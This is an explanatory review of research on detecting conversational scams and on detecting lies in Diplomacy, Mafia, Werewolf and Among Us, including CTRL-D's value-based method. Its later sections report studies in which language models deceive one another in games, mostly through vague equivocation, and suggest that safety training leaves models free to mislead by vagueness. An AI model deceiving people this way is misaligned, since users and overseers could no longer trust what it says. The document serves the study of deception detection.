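# Detecting Scams in Open Conversation, and Why It Is Harder than Detecting Lies in Games

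## Conversational scams and what it means to detect one

A conversational scam is a fraud in which the scammer persuades the victim, over several exchanges, to give up money, data or access to an account. The exchanges may take place by text message, on a dating app or by telephone, and they may last ten minutes or three months. Automated detection means using software to recognise such a conversation, preferably before the victim complies. Researchers study part of the problem in games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiated alliances, because a game leaves a record of who deceived whom. How far their results apply to scams depends on how scam conversations work and on what counts as detecting one.

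In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) recorded a scam from its first message, using a language model as a decoy to play a 53-year-old software engineer called Jason. On the social network Truth Social, a stranger told Jason that his posts were interesting and began following him. Over the next five days the stranger asked about his age, job and routine, claimed to be a beautician from Ukraine, and sent a selfie. In the twelfth message, the stranger proposed moving to WhatsApp or Telegram. On WhatsApp, the stranger sent morning greetings, chatted about meals and exercise, and shared more photos. The stranger then sent a link to a bitcoin magazine, asked whether Jason had heard of bitcoin, mentioned a family member's expertise and offered to teach him. On day 12 the stranger pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official app store. The researchers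 ended the conversation after 28 days without installing it.

A real victim might have gone on to pay. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes how these scams usually end. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake investment platform, which displays fake profits, and the scammers offer loans to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand "taxes and fees" and then disappear. Some victims are later targeted by a second scam that promises to recover their money.

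### Length, stages and losses

Spokoyny and colleagues sort scams by how long the scammer has to keep talking. Scammers send single lures, such as a fake lottery prize or an unpaid parcel fee, in bulk, and these need little or no conversation. Tech-support and account-recovery frauds take longer, though rarely more than a few days, because the scammer has to hold the victim's attention until the victim gives up a password, remote access to a computer or a first payment. The Jason conversation is a romance-baiting scam, often called "pig butchering", in which weeks or months of friendship or romance lead up to a fake investment.

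The same researchers put the usual loss per victim at under $2,000 for lures and tech-support calls, and at tens or hundreds of thousands for the long scams. In the FBI's complaint data, dividing losses by complaints gives about $1,130 for phishing and spoofing and $118,500 for investment fraud, which fit those ranges, but $44,700 for tech-support fraud, which is far higher. People who lose a great deal are probably more likely to complain, so these averages overstate the typical loss. Still, short scams can be ruinous too. According to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* (2026), some of the costliest impostor scams began with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, after which the scammers persuaded victims to move their money to "protect" it.

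A long scam has three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction. In *PreScam*, a collection of scam conversations reconstructed from victims' reports, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) call these stages initial contact, engagement and termination, where termination is the point at which the scammer tries to take money, credentials or other assets. They put the stages in a fixed order and assign each message to exactly one. In real scams, however, extraction can repeat, with deposits followed by loans and then fees. Spokoyny and colleagues point out that some scammers never ask for money, but lead the victim to ask whether they may invest too. A detector designed to raise an alarm before the scammer's request would not work as intended in those cases, because the scammer never makes one.

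Reported losses are large and rising. For 2025, the FBI counted $20.9 billion in losses across all internet crime, of which $17.7 billion came from fraud. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion, with cryptocurrency investment scams alone costing victims $7.2 billion. Confidence and romance fraud accounted for $929 million, but the split between investment and romance fraud is partly an artefact of classification. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so a romance that ended in a fake investment could be counted under either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, keeps a separate tally. Its statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gives $15.9 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025 from 3 million reports, including $7.9 billion from investment scams. The two totals can't be added together because the FBI's complaint center also contributes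 reports to the FTC's database.

The FTC estimated that fraud cost victims up to $195.9 billion in 2024, including losses they never reported. That is roughly sixteen times the $12 billion or so that people reported that year. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about victims who don't report, so it is best read as a ceiling. Spokoyny and colleagues cite a study that traced cryptocurrency wallets and estimated losses from romance-baiting scams at $75 billion for 2020 to 2024. There is no official figure for conversational scams alone. In *Consumer Protection*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress that federal agencies have no common definition of a scam or government-wide estimate of losses, and that the FBI's complaint form has no field for marking a complaint as a scam.

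### False statements, deception, manipulation and fraud

Scam detection overlaps with lie detection less than one might expect, and the Jason conversation shows where the two differ.

An honest person can make a false statement by mistake. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies only if they believe their statement is false and intend the listener to believe it is true. The stranger's claim to be a Ukrainian beautician may well be a lie, but someone would have to find the sender to confirm it. Even a proven falsehood would be weak evidence of a scam, since many people on dating apps understate their age by a few years without planning to rob anyone.

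Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Unlike lying, it has to succeed, and it doesn't require a false statement. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a true but misleading statement a palter. Questions, greetings and silence can also deceive. When the stranger sent Jason a magazine link and asked whether he had heard of bitcoin, the magazine was real and the question made no claim, but they encouraged the false belief that the subject had come up by chance.

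Manipulation is steering someone's decision by exploiting trust, fear, hope or haste, though philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Its examples include charming people, making them feel guilty and playing on their fears. None of these examples requires a false statement. When Jason mentioned going to bed by 23:00, the stranger replied with a bedtime of around 23:30. The reply might have been true. It pointed to a small similarity between them, as friends also do, so the message alone gives a detector almost no evidence of a scam.

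Fraud is a legal category, and in some places a very broad one. Under the United Kingdom's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. A representation is false if it is "untrue or misleading" and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. It can be implied, and it can be about the speaker's own state of mind. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, adds in its guidance on the Act that no gain or loss needs to have occurred. A friendly greeting could therefore arguably be fraud as soon as it is sent, if the sender meant it as the first step towards emptying an account. The fraud would depend on the sender's purpose, and the chat may contain no statement that anyone could check for days.

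### What a detector receives and returns

The simplest detector receives one message and labels it scam or not. That suits a parcel-fee text, where the lure and the request arrive together. For a long scam, the natural input is the conversation so far. Sun and colleagues give the model this input after each turn, and it returns a risk score between 0 and 1 that rises as the conversation nears extraction. Software can raise an alarm when the score crosses a chosen threshold. The alarm may be a warning on the victim's screen, a delay on the transfer or a referral to a human investigator. A third kind of input is the payment itself, with its amount, its recipient and the history of the account.

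Which of these inputs a detector gets depends on who runs it. Sun and colleagues have banking platforms and messaging applications in mind. In the Jason case, Truth Social carried only the opening messages, and WhatsApp carried the courtship and the pitch. A bank would have had a record of a transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange but none of the conversation. Only the phone handled everything, though software there needs permission to read what other apps display. A company that provides AI models might notice a customer using one to write affectionate messages to dozens of strangers, but it would not normally receive the strangers' replies.

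The victim might also describe the new friend to a chatbot and ask for its opinion. The chatbot then has only the victim's account, which is likely to omit whatever the victim thought unremarkable. Victims also ask only if they have begun to suspect something, and many have not. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being scammed.

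### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 100 finished conversations, of which 10 are scams. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of real scams that the detector catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest conversations that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. More than half of the detector's alarms are false even though it flags only 10% of honest conversations, because honest conversations outnumber scams nine to one. The *base rate* is the share of scams among all the conversations examined, here 10%. It would be far lower on a real messaging service, which would also lower precision.

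All of these except the base rate depend on where the operator sets the threshold. A common measure for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold is the *AUC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen scam a higher score than a randomly chosen honest conversation. The 10 scams and 90 honest conversations in the table form 900 such pairs. If the scam has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.90; guessing would give 0.5. Because the AUC compares one scam with one honest conversation at a time, it is unaffected by how rare scams are, and it can make a detector look better than it is when they are very rare. Sun and colleagues therefore also report a measure built from precision and recall.

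In long conversations, it also matters how early a detector raises an alarm. Sun and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that its false positive rate is 10%, then count how many turns before the extraction stage the risk score first crosses the threshold. They call this *alert time*. In the Jason conversation, an alarm at the proposal to change apps would have come a week before the push to install the trading app.

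It also matters whether a false positive rate is measured per message or per conversation. A detector that rescores a chat after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each message carried an independent 10% risk, 88% of honest twenty-message chats would trigger at least one. In practice, scores for successive messages are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a 10% rate per message is still much worse than 10% per conversation.

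Scams are harder to detect than lies in a game if a detector misses more of them, raises more false alarms, or raises the alarm later. An operator can usually improve one of these measures by making another worse. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more scams but also flags more honest people. Waiting for more messages makes the judgement easier but leaves less time to act on it. A fair comparison therefore has to hold two of the measures constant, or at least report all three.

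## Catching lies in Diplomacy by working out what an offer is worth

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by capturing 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Before each turn the players negotiate, mostly in private and in pairs, and their promises aren't binding. Everyone then submits written orders, which take effect simultaneously. There are no dice. When two units fight over a territory, the one with more support wins, and players may order their units to support another player's. Few players get far without allies. But a solo victory is the most prestigious result, so every ally has a reason to turn on the others eventually.

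The players' orders form a record that a computer can read. If Italy promises France that it will move an army to Munich, the orders show at the end of the turn whether Italy did so.

### How people lie in the game, and how seldom anyone notices

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, collected 249 online games containing 145,000 messages and looked for betrayals that surprised the victim. In one, Germany proposed a joint campaign and Austria answered, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through," then invaded Germany. The researchers counted two players as friends if their orders had repeatedly supported each other's units over at least three turns, and counted a betrayal when one friend attacked the other. Young friendships break more often than old ones, so they paired each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar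 stage of a game. They compared only messages that the players sent while both were still cooperating.

The future betrayers wrote more positively than players in the lasting friendships. They also used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did, perhaps because they knew there was nothing to plan. They were slightly more polite than their victims, though that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers reported that a model using such cues could anticipate betrayal better than the players. The players were easy to beat, however, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the victim was still helping the betrayer. Warmth is also an unreliable warning sign, because most warm allies are not planning a betrayal.

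A betrayal on the board differs slightly from a lie in a message. To study lies directly, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, had the players in twelve games mark each message they sent as true or false, and each message they received as believable or suspicious. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 lies among the 17,289 messages in those games, or 4.9%. Researchers use the senders' labels as *ground truth*, the correct answers against which they score a detector. These labels come from the one person who knew whether the message was a lie, and they cover lies that never show up in the orders, such as a false excuse for replying late, but they depend on players taking the trouble to label honestly.

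About one message in twenty is a lie, which may seem low for a game famous for treachery. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop the Diplomacy program Cicero, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that every lie makes the other player less likely to trust you afterwards, so lies work only if you use them sparingly. A player can also mislead an ally for years of game time with true statements and a few omissions, and none of those messages would be labelled as lies.

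Players are bad at spotting lies. In the games that Peskov and colleagues recorded, recipients caught about 20% of the lies, and only a quarter of their suspicions were correct. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later found even worse results in 24 games where 69 human players faced Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates in English and plays at least as well as strong humans. Each game had two to four people, Cicero played the remaining countries, and players had ten minutes to talk each turn. They labelled the messages they sent and received, much as in the earlier games.

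The human players sent one another 2,276 messages and marked 45 of them as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages and were right about five. Those five are 0.2% of all messages, which is the figure the paper reports, and 11% of the lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies.

Players also suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other, although it broke promises less often. People thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. When the researchers compared promised moves with actual orders, they found broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. The software used for this comparison made many mistakes, so the exact rates of broken promises are uncertain. Players knew beforehand that a program was taking part and soon learned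 to recognise it, and some may have mistaken its odd manner for dishonesty.

### Turning an offer into three numbers

Wongkamjan and several of the same colleagues then built CTRL-D ("CounTerfactual RL against Deception"), a detector that works out what an offer is worth to each side. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and the counterfactuals are moves the players could make but may never choose. CTRL-D compares what happens if the proposer keeps a promise with what happens if they break it.

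The program first uses a parser, software that analyses the structure of a sentence, to translate the offer into a *logical form*, a list of explicit actions that it can evaluate. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Austria writes to its ally Italy: "Help, Turkey will definitely attack me in Serbia, please support hold!" In the logical form, Austria's unit in Serbia stays where it is and an Italian unit supports it.

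This translation is easy for people but hard for software, because players leave out whatever the board makes obvious. For the Cicero study, Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators write out the meaning of 8,878 utterances from the earlier games. Half contained no action in the game ("Lemme think about your idea"), and only 598 gave every detail needed. Most of the rest left out a unit's type, its location or its owner. Training the parser on these examples, along with information about who was writing to whom, raised its agreement with the annotators from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

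CTRL-D then uses Cicero's *value function*, a trained estimate of how well a player will do from a given position if the players make certain moves. Cicero's estimates are worth using because it is very good at the game. It won 20 of the 24 games in the study with human players.

Player j asks player i to make the move âᵢ and promises to make the move âⱼ in return. The move that i would otherwise make is aᵢ, which the program takes from Cicero's method for choosing moves, and aⱼ is a move that j could make instead of keeping the promise. The value function uᵢ(x, y) estimates how well i will do if i plays x and j plays y, and uⱼ(x, y) does the same for j. Both functions also depend on the board and the other players' moves, which this notation leaves out. CTRL-D computes three differences.

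*Bait* is what the recipient gains by accepting the offer, provided that the proposer keeps the promise:

U₁ = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

*Switch* is what the recipient loses, having accepted, if the proposer breaks the promise:

U₂ = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

*Edge* is what a proposer who breaks the promise gains from the recipient's having accepted:

U₃ = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

In the Austrian example, Italy has an army in Trieste that could support Serbia or attack Vienna. Austria could hold in Serbia as promised, or attack Trieste while the Italian army supports Serbia. Suppose the value function gave the following invented estimates, on a scale where 1 is certain victory.

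| Italy's move | Austria's move | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Serbia | Holds in Serbia | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Attacks Vienna | Holds in Serbia | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Supports Serbia | Attacks Trieste | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Attacks Vienna | Attacks Trieste | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The bait is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, which is what Italy gains by helping if Austria is honest. The switch is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, so Italy loses more than twice that amount if Austria is lying. The edge is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08, which is how much better Austria does with Italy's agreement to help if it plans to attack Trieste. For the position in the paper, where Austria's offer was a trap, Cicero's value function gave a bait of about 0.054, a switch of 0.102 and an edge of 0.011.

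If a second Italian unit had been guarding Trieste, the attack would have failed and the switch would have been much smaller, even though Austria could have sent the same message. Reading the words alone would miss this difference. But the three values measure how much the proposer would gain by lying, and an honest ally may also stand to gain from lying. The bait is positive for any attractive offer, and the edge can be positive just because the proposer asked for something useful. The switch covers only a betrayal in the same turn, so an offer that Austria honours this spring in order to attack in the autumn would look safer than it is.

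Alarms based on the values alone worked badly. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried raising one whenever bait, switch and edge all exceeded set thresholds. This caught 43% of lies, but only 14% of the alarms were correct. Using a weighted sum of the three values instead caught 21% of lies, and 25% of the alarms were correct.

CTRL-D therefore combines the values with the message. BERT, a small language model from the late 2010s, converts the text into a long list of numbers, and the program appends bait, switch and edge. A three-layer neural network then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the message is to be deceptive. The researchers trained the network on 1,844 messages from the twelve games with players' labels. Experts had written the logical forms for 344 of these messages, including 59 lies, and the parser produced the rest.

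### The test on players' own labels

For the main test, the researchers drew another 1,000 messages from the same collection, 80 of them lies. CTRL-D flagged 19 of the lies and one of the 920 honest messages, for a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with a stronger text model (RoBERTa) | 0.767 | 0.413 |
| The players themselves | 0.252 | 0.203 |
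| Earlier neural network (Peskov and colleagues) | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promises with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given bait, switch and edge | 0.081 | 0.575 |

The comparison with the players is the most informative, because their recall is close to CTRL-D's. Both caught between a fifth and a quarter of the lies, but the players made three wrong suspicions for every correct one, whereas CTRL-D made almost none. A player could act on an alert from CTRL-D with some confidence, but the absence of an alert would be very weak evidence of honesty, since CTRL-D missed three lies out of four.

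The language model in the table is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers gave it the board, the message and the orders that Cicero would have issued in the sender's place, then asked whether the sender was being deceptive. It flagged 45.5% of all messages, including 412 honest ones. Its precision was 0.095, barely above the 0.080 expected from flagging messages at random, since 8% of the messages were lies. When the researchers added bait, switch and edge to the prompt, the model flagged even more messages, and its precision fell to what random flagging would achieve.

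Part of the trouble was that Llama had to compare messages with the orders Cicero predicted. In one honest message, France said it was supporting a fleet move in the western Mediterranean and asked for help in Spain. Cicero's predicted orders for France included an army holding in Munich. Llama misinterpreted that as an attack on Germany and labelled the message deceptive on the grounds that France was contradicting itself. A position in Diplomacy usually allows several sensible sets of orders, so a human who promises different orders from those Cicero predicts isn't necessarily lying. Telling Llama to count how many of the sender's promised orders differed from the predicted ones reduced the false alarms, but it then caught only 6.5% of the lies.

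This result doesn't show that language models can't detect lies in Diplomacy. The experiment used Llama as a *zero-shot model*, a general model answering a prompt without further training on labelled examples of the task, whereas CTRL-D had learned from 1,844 labelled messages. The paper's introduction describes the Llama model as fine-tuned, which would mean it had received such training. Llama 3.1 8B was also small even when it was new.

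CTRL-D's figures are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. The detector raised only 20 alarms, so a standard 95% interval for its precision runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. When the researchers replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind, the detector caught about 33 lies instead of 19 but raised around ten false alarms instead of one. They were unsure why precision had fallen. A different alarm threshold might explain some of the drop, but they report only one operating point for each version, so readers can't compare the two at the same false positive rate.

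Lies also made up a larger share of the test sample (8%) than of the full collection (4.9%). This matters little here, because precision would be about 92% at the lower rate if everything else stayed the same. A more serious concern is that the test and training messages came from the same twelve games. The same people probably wrote some of both, so a text model might have learned how particular players write when they lie.

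The paper leaves open how much the value function contributes. Bait, switch and edge did poorly without the text, but the researchers don't report how the same classifier performed with the text alone. Peskov and colleagues' network is only a rough substitute because it had a different design. Combining the text with the three measures worked on these games, but showing that calculating an offer's worth is what makes lies detectable would require the text-only comparison.

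### The test on Meta's games

The twelve labelled games are a small sample, so the researchers also ran the detectors on messages from a much larger collection that Meta had supplied. It holds 40,000 games from the website webDiplomacy and 13 million messages by humans and Cicero. Nobody had labelled the lies in it, so human reviewers checked the messages each detector flagged. They read the earlier conversation and both players' final orders, and judged whether the sender had done what the proposal promised.

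CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and the reviewers agreed with 72.7% of its alarms. The version of Llama that compared promises with predicted orders flagged 6.6%, and the reviewers agreed with 28.2% of its alarms. When asked directly, Llama flagged 41.3% of messages, which was too many to check.

Precision fell clearly, from 0.950 to 0.727, though CTRL-D still did far better than Llama. The two figures measure slightly different things. In the first test a lie was whatever the sender had marked as one, while in the second it was a promise that the sender's orders contradicted. The 0.727 could be too high, because a player can break a promise after an honest change of mind. It could also be too low, because a lie about a conversation with a third country would leave no trace in the orders, so the reviewers might have counted a correct alarm as a false one.

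The second test also gives no recall, because the reviewers checked only the messages that the detectors had flagged. If about 5% of all the messages were lies, as in the labelled games, CTRL-D would have caught roughly a fifth of the lies. That estimate would fit the first test, but the 5% is doubtful because the data include Cicero's messages. Cicero's designers tied its messages to the moves it planned, so it generally did not lie about those moves.

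### The lies that CTRL-D missed

CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies in the main test. Of these, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could turn into a logical form. The three formulas need a proposed move as input, so without one the detector can use only the wording.

Many lies in Diplomacy propose no move that Cicero could evaluate. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the labelled lies by keyword, counting a lie as a deceptive move if it contained a word such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". Only 286 of the 842 lies did, about a third. The others included "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about." and an offer of friendship with good wishes for the game. The sender of the first was presumably sure, and the sender of the second presumably had no friendly intentions, but neither message proposed a move. Such lies are also the most similar to the greetings and small talk at the start of a romance-baiting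 scam.

The other 20 missed lies contained a proposal that the parser got wrong. In one, Germany described where two of its armies would go, promised to stay out of the North Sea and called the recipient a trustworthy neighbour. Llama caught this one. The researchers corrected the 20 logical forms by hand and ran CTRL-D again. Recall rose from 0.238 to 0.300, or about five more lies caught. So even with accurate parsing, CTRL-D would have missed around 15 of the 20.

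The method may miss a lie for several reasons. Cicero's value function may have misjudged the position, or the lie may have been meant to pay off in a later turn. A player may also tell a lie that brings no advantage, through a miscalculation or for fun. When the researchers restricted the test to messages that explicitly proposed moves, which suit the method best, precision fell to 0.868 and recall reached 0.413, so the method still missed more than half of the lies.

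The single false alarm in the main test shows the opposite error. Germany told Russia that Austria had asked for help putting pressure on Warsaw. It recommended that Russia move into Galicia and promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet on defence. The calculation correctly showed that Germany stood to gain in the short term by breaking that promise, but Germany kept it. No estimate of what the two sides stood to gain could have determined whether Germany would keep its word.

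Checking whether a player kept a promise is difficult, even though it requires no prediction. In the Cicero study, Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare the moves players had promised with the orders they later gave. On a sample of about 4,800 messages, it found 71% of the broken promises, but only 51% of its reports were correct. Many errors came from parsing complicated English. The software also looked back only one message, so it missed promises that players had negotiated over a longer exchange, and it could not tell when a player broke a general agreement to be allies.

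### Newer models and live players

No one appears to have published a repeat of the CTRL-D test with a language model from 2025 or 2026. Two 2025 papers study language models and Diplomacy, but neither measures how well a model spots a lie. *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides software that lets any language model play the full game, and examines how models make promises, betray their neighbours and are persuaded by each other. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* uses a language model to label the tactics in players' messages and relates them to success on the board.

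A current frontier model would almost certainly understand a Diplomacy position better than Llama 3.1 8B, and would be less likely to confuse an unexpected order with a dishonest one. It is harder to guess whether it would catch many more lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 3,653 models that classify written or transcribed statements as true or deceptive. It estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% where half the statements were lies, and found that large language models did no better than much simpler statistical methods. However, only twelve of the studies in that comparison used large language models, and much of the field works with fake reviews and stories about past experiences. In Diplomacy, a stronger model could use the board and the record of earlier dealings, which those texts lack.

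The nearest direct evidence comes from Avalon, another game of hidden loyalties. In *Looking Into The Past* (2026), a prompted language model judged 480 messages from the game, half of them deceptive. Its accuracy ranged from 51% to 55% across five versions of the prompt, against 50% for guessing. The main version supplied the rules and a single message, so the model had little besides the wording to go on.

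CTRL-D has apparently not been tested with live players either, though Wongkamjan and colleagues say they hope to do so. They intend its alerts as *friction*, a warning or delay meant to make a person reconsider before acting. High precision should help, since people soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. But most lies would trigger no alert, and a player who trusts the system might relax when none appears.

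The study closest to a live trial gave players strategic advice instead of warnings about lies. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, 2024) adapted Cicero to suggest moves and messages to human players during a dozen games. The advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them. Reading it could help even players who did not follow it. It is therefore plausible that players would make good use of a warning about a particular offer, but the study did not measure whether anyone became better at recognising a lie.

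## Hidden-role games, and whether signs of lying carry over

Diplomacy players choose whether and when to lie, whereas hidden-role games give some players roles that require it. The original is Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff devised in 1986, and Werewolf is the same game with a different story. A few players are secretly made the mafia and know who the other members are. The rest, called bystanders, know only their own role. Each night the mafia choose a bystander to eliminate. Each day the surviving players discuss who the mafia might be and vote someone out. The bystanders win by voting out every mafioso, and the mafia win once they make up half of the survivors. Many versions add special roles, such as a seer who learns one player's allegiance each night. In the video game Among Us, impostors kill crewmates doing tasks around a map, and everyone talks when someone reports a body or calls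 a meeting.

Researchers can score a detector on a player's role, on a single statement or on the group's vote. Roles are the easiest to score, because the game records them, but having a deceptive role isn't the same as lying. A mafioso who says hello hasn't lied, and a bystander may accuse an innocent player in good faith. Scoring statements requires a label for each one, which the game doesn't supply. The vote shows whether anyone acted on a suspicion, but it also depends on persuasion, since a bystander who spots a mafioso still has to convince the others.

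### People lying to people

For *Putting the Con in Context*, Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) recruited 460 people online to play Mafia by text and analysed 44 of the games. A typical game had nine or ten players, two of them mafiosi. Players had two and a half minutes to talk each in-game day and earned $2.50 for taking part. The mafia won about twice as often as the bystanders.

The researchers built three detectors to identify players' roles from the daytime conversation. The first used BERT, the text model in CTRL-D, and saw only the suspect's own messages. The second used BERT to judge each message together with the conversation before it, then averaged the results for each player. The third used GPT-2, an early text generator, which the researchers trained to write as either a mafioso or a bystander. They compared how probable the suspect's messages were under each role, then adjusted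 for how common mafiosi were.

The researchers trained the detectors on 39 games and tested them on the other five, which had 39 players who spoke, ten of them mafiosi. The two detectors that read the whole conversation classified 74% of players correctly, the same share as calling everyone a bystander would have (29 of 39). *F1* is a more useful measure here because it combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and doesn't count innocent players correctly cleared. Both detectors had an F1 of 0.50, against 0.26 for random guessing. The researchers had labelled the ten players each detector ranked most suspicious as mafiosi, so each found five of the ten mafiosi and wrongly accused five bystanders. The detector that read only the suspect's own messages found four. Reading the whole conversation may have helped, but a difference of one mafioso is weak evidence.

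To see what GPT-2 might have learned, the researchers labelled only five training games by hand. In those games, mafiosi mentioned other players about twice as often as bystanders did and never expressed confusion. In one test game, the detector gave its highest probability of being mafia, 0.98, to a bystander who kept talking about other players. Bystanders are supposed to look for suspects, so the most diligent of them can resemble the mafia.

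People find it hard to spot a liar even when they can see and hear the person. In *To Tell The Truth*, Hazra and Majumder (2023) transcribed 150 sessions of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Four judges questioned them and voted for the one they believed. The judges were right 41.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Unlike Mafia, this game includes a signed affidavit about the real person, so some answers can be compared with known facts. GPT-4, given the affidavit, the transcript and two worked examples, was right in only 34.7% of sessions. Hazra and Majumder then had language models check each exchange against the affidavit and look for ambiguity, overconfidence and half-truths before deciding. This way, the best models performed about as well as the judges.

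### Models lying to models

In several studies from late 2025 and 2026, language models play every role. This makes games easy to produce, but the results describe how models deceive, which may differ from how people do.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared how well language models and people deceive in Mafia. They had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games under rules modelled on those of Ibraheem and colleagues. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo transcripts of these games and of 28 of the earlier human games, and asked it to name the two mafiosi in each. It named at least one correctly for 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, where guessing would have given 38% and 40%. The researchers concluded that the models deceived better than people.

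That conclusion is premature. The researchers cut each game off after successive days and counted every cut as a separate transcript, so the 198 transcripts came from only 63 games. A gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The models' conversations were also far longer than the people's. The models wrote about 269 messages per game, averaging 110 words each, while the people wrote about 73, averaging six words. GPT-4 Turbo may have struggled with the longer transcripts for reasons unrelated to skill at lying.

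The comparison with guessing also overstates the detector's skill. Its explanations show that it knew who had died each night, and the mafia kill only bystanders. By the third day of a model game, two players were therefore known to be bystanders. Picking two names at random from the remaining eight would catch at least one mafioso 46% of the time, compared with 38% when picking from all ten. The detector did so 69% of the time at that point, so it was using other evidence too, but it had access to the voting record as well as the conversation.

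*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) is the main recent test of detecting lies in single statements. It used 100 games of Werewolf, each with eight language-model players. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right 72% of the time. But speakers had marked 69% of all statements as deceptive, so random accusations would have been right almost as often. The players' suspicion scores had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58, slightly better than guessing.

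The labels are doubtful because villagers, who have no secret allegiance to protect, marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, compared with 76% for werewolves. The models seem to have labeled ordinary caution as deception. The paper's figures also conflict. The abstract lists 7,320 statements and has werewolves deceiving in 31% of turns, but the table by role covers only 324 statements. According to the text, players caught outright inventions more reliably than omissions, but another table shows the opposite. The low AUC is plausible, but the more detailed results are too unreliable to build on.

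In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 and used Google's Gemini model to sort the deceptive remarks by type. Of these remarks, 91.2% were equivocations (vague or noncommittal statements), such as a player saying it was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact; Gemini could not classify the rest. In a sample of 50 remarks, Gemini's labels matched those of human coders 86% of the time.

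If those labels are right, a program that compared every claim with the game's log would catch only about one deceptive remark in 45. However, the researchers found no reliable link between any type of deception, including evasion, and who won. Impostors equivocated more in games where players ejected more people, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure, but such games probably also had more meetings and so more remarks of every kind. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be vague. If so, the 91.2% reflects the model's training and is a poor guide to how human liars talk.

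A detector may also learn something other than deception. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between language models. A simple classifier based on short character sequences could tell the werewolf side from the honest side with 85.7% accuracy. But within the honest side, a similar classifier could tell players with special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy. Seers, for example, talk about different things from villagers because they have inspections to report. The first classifier may have relied on the same sort of difference.

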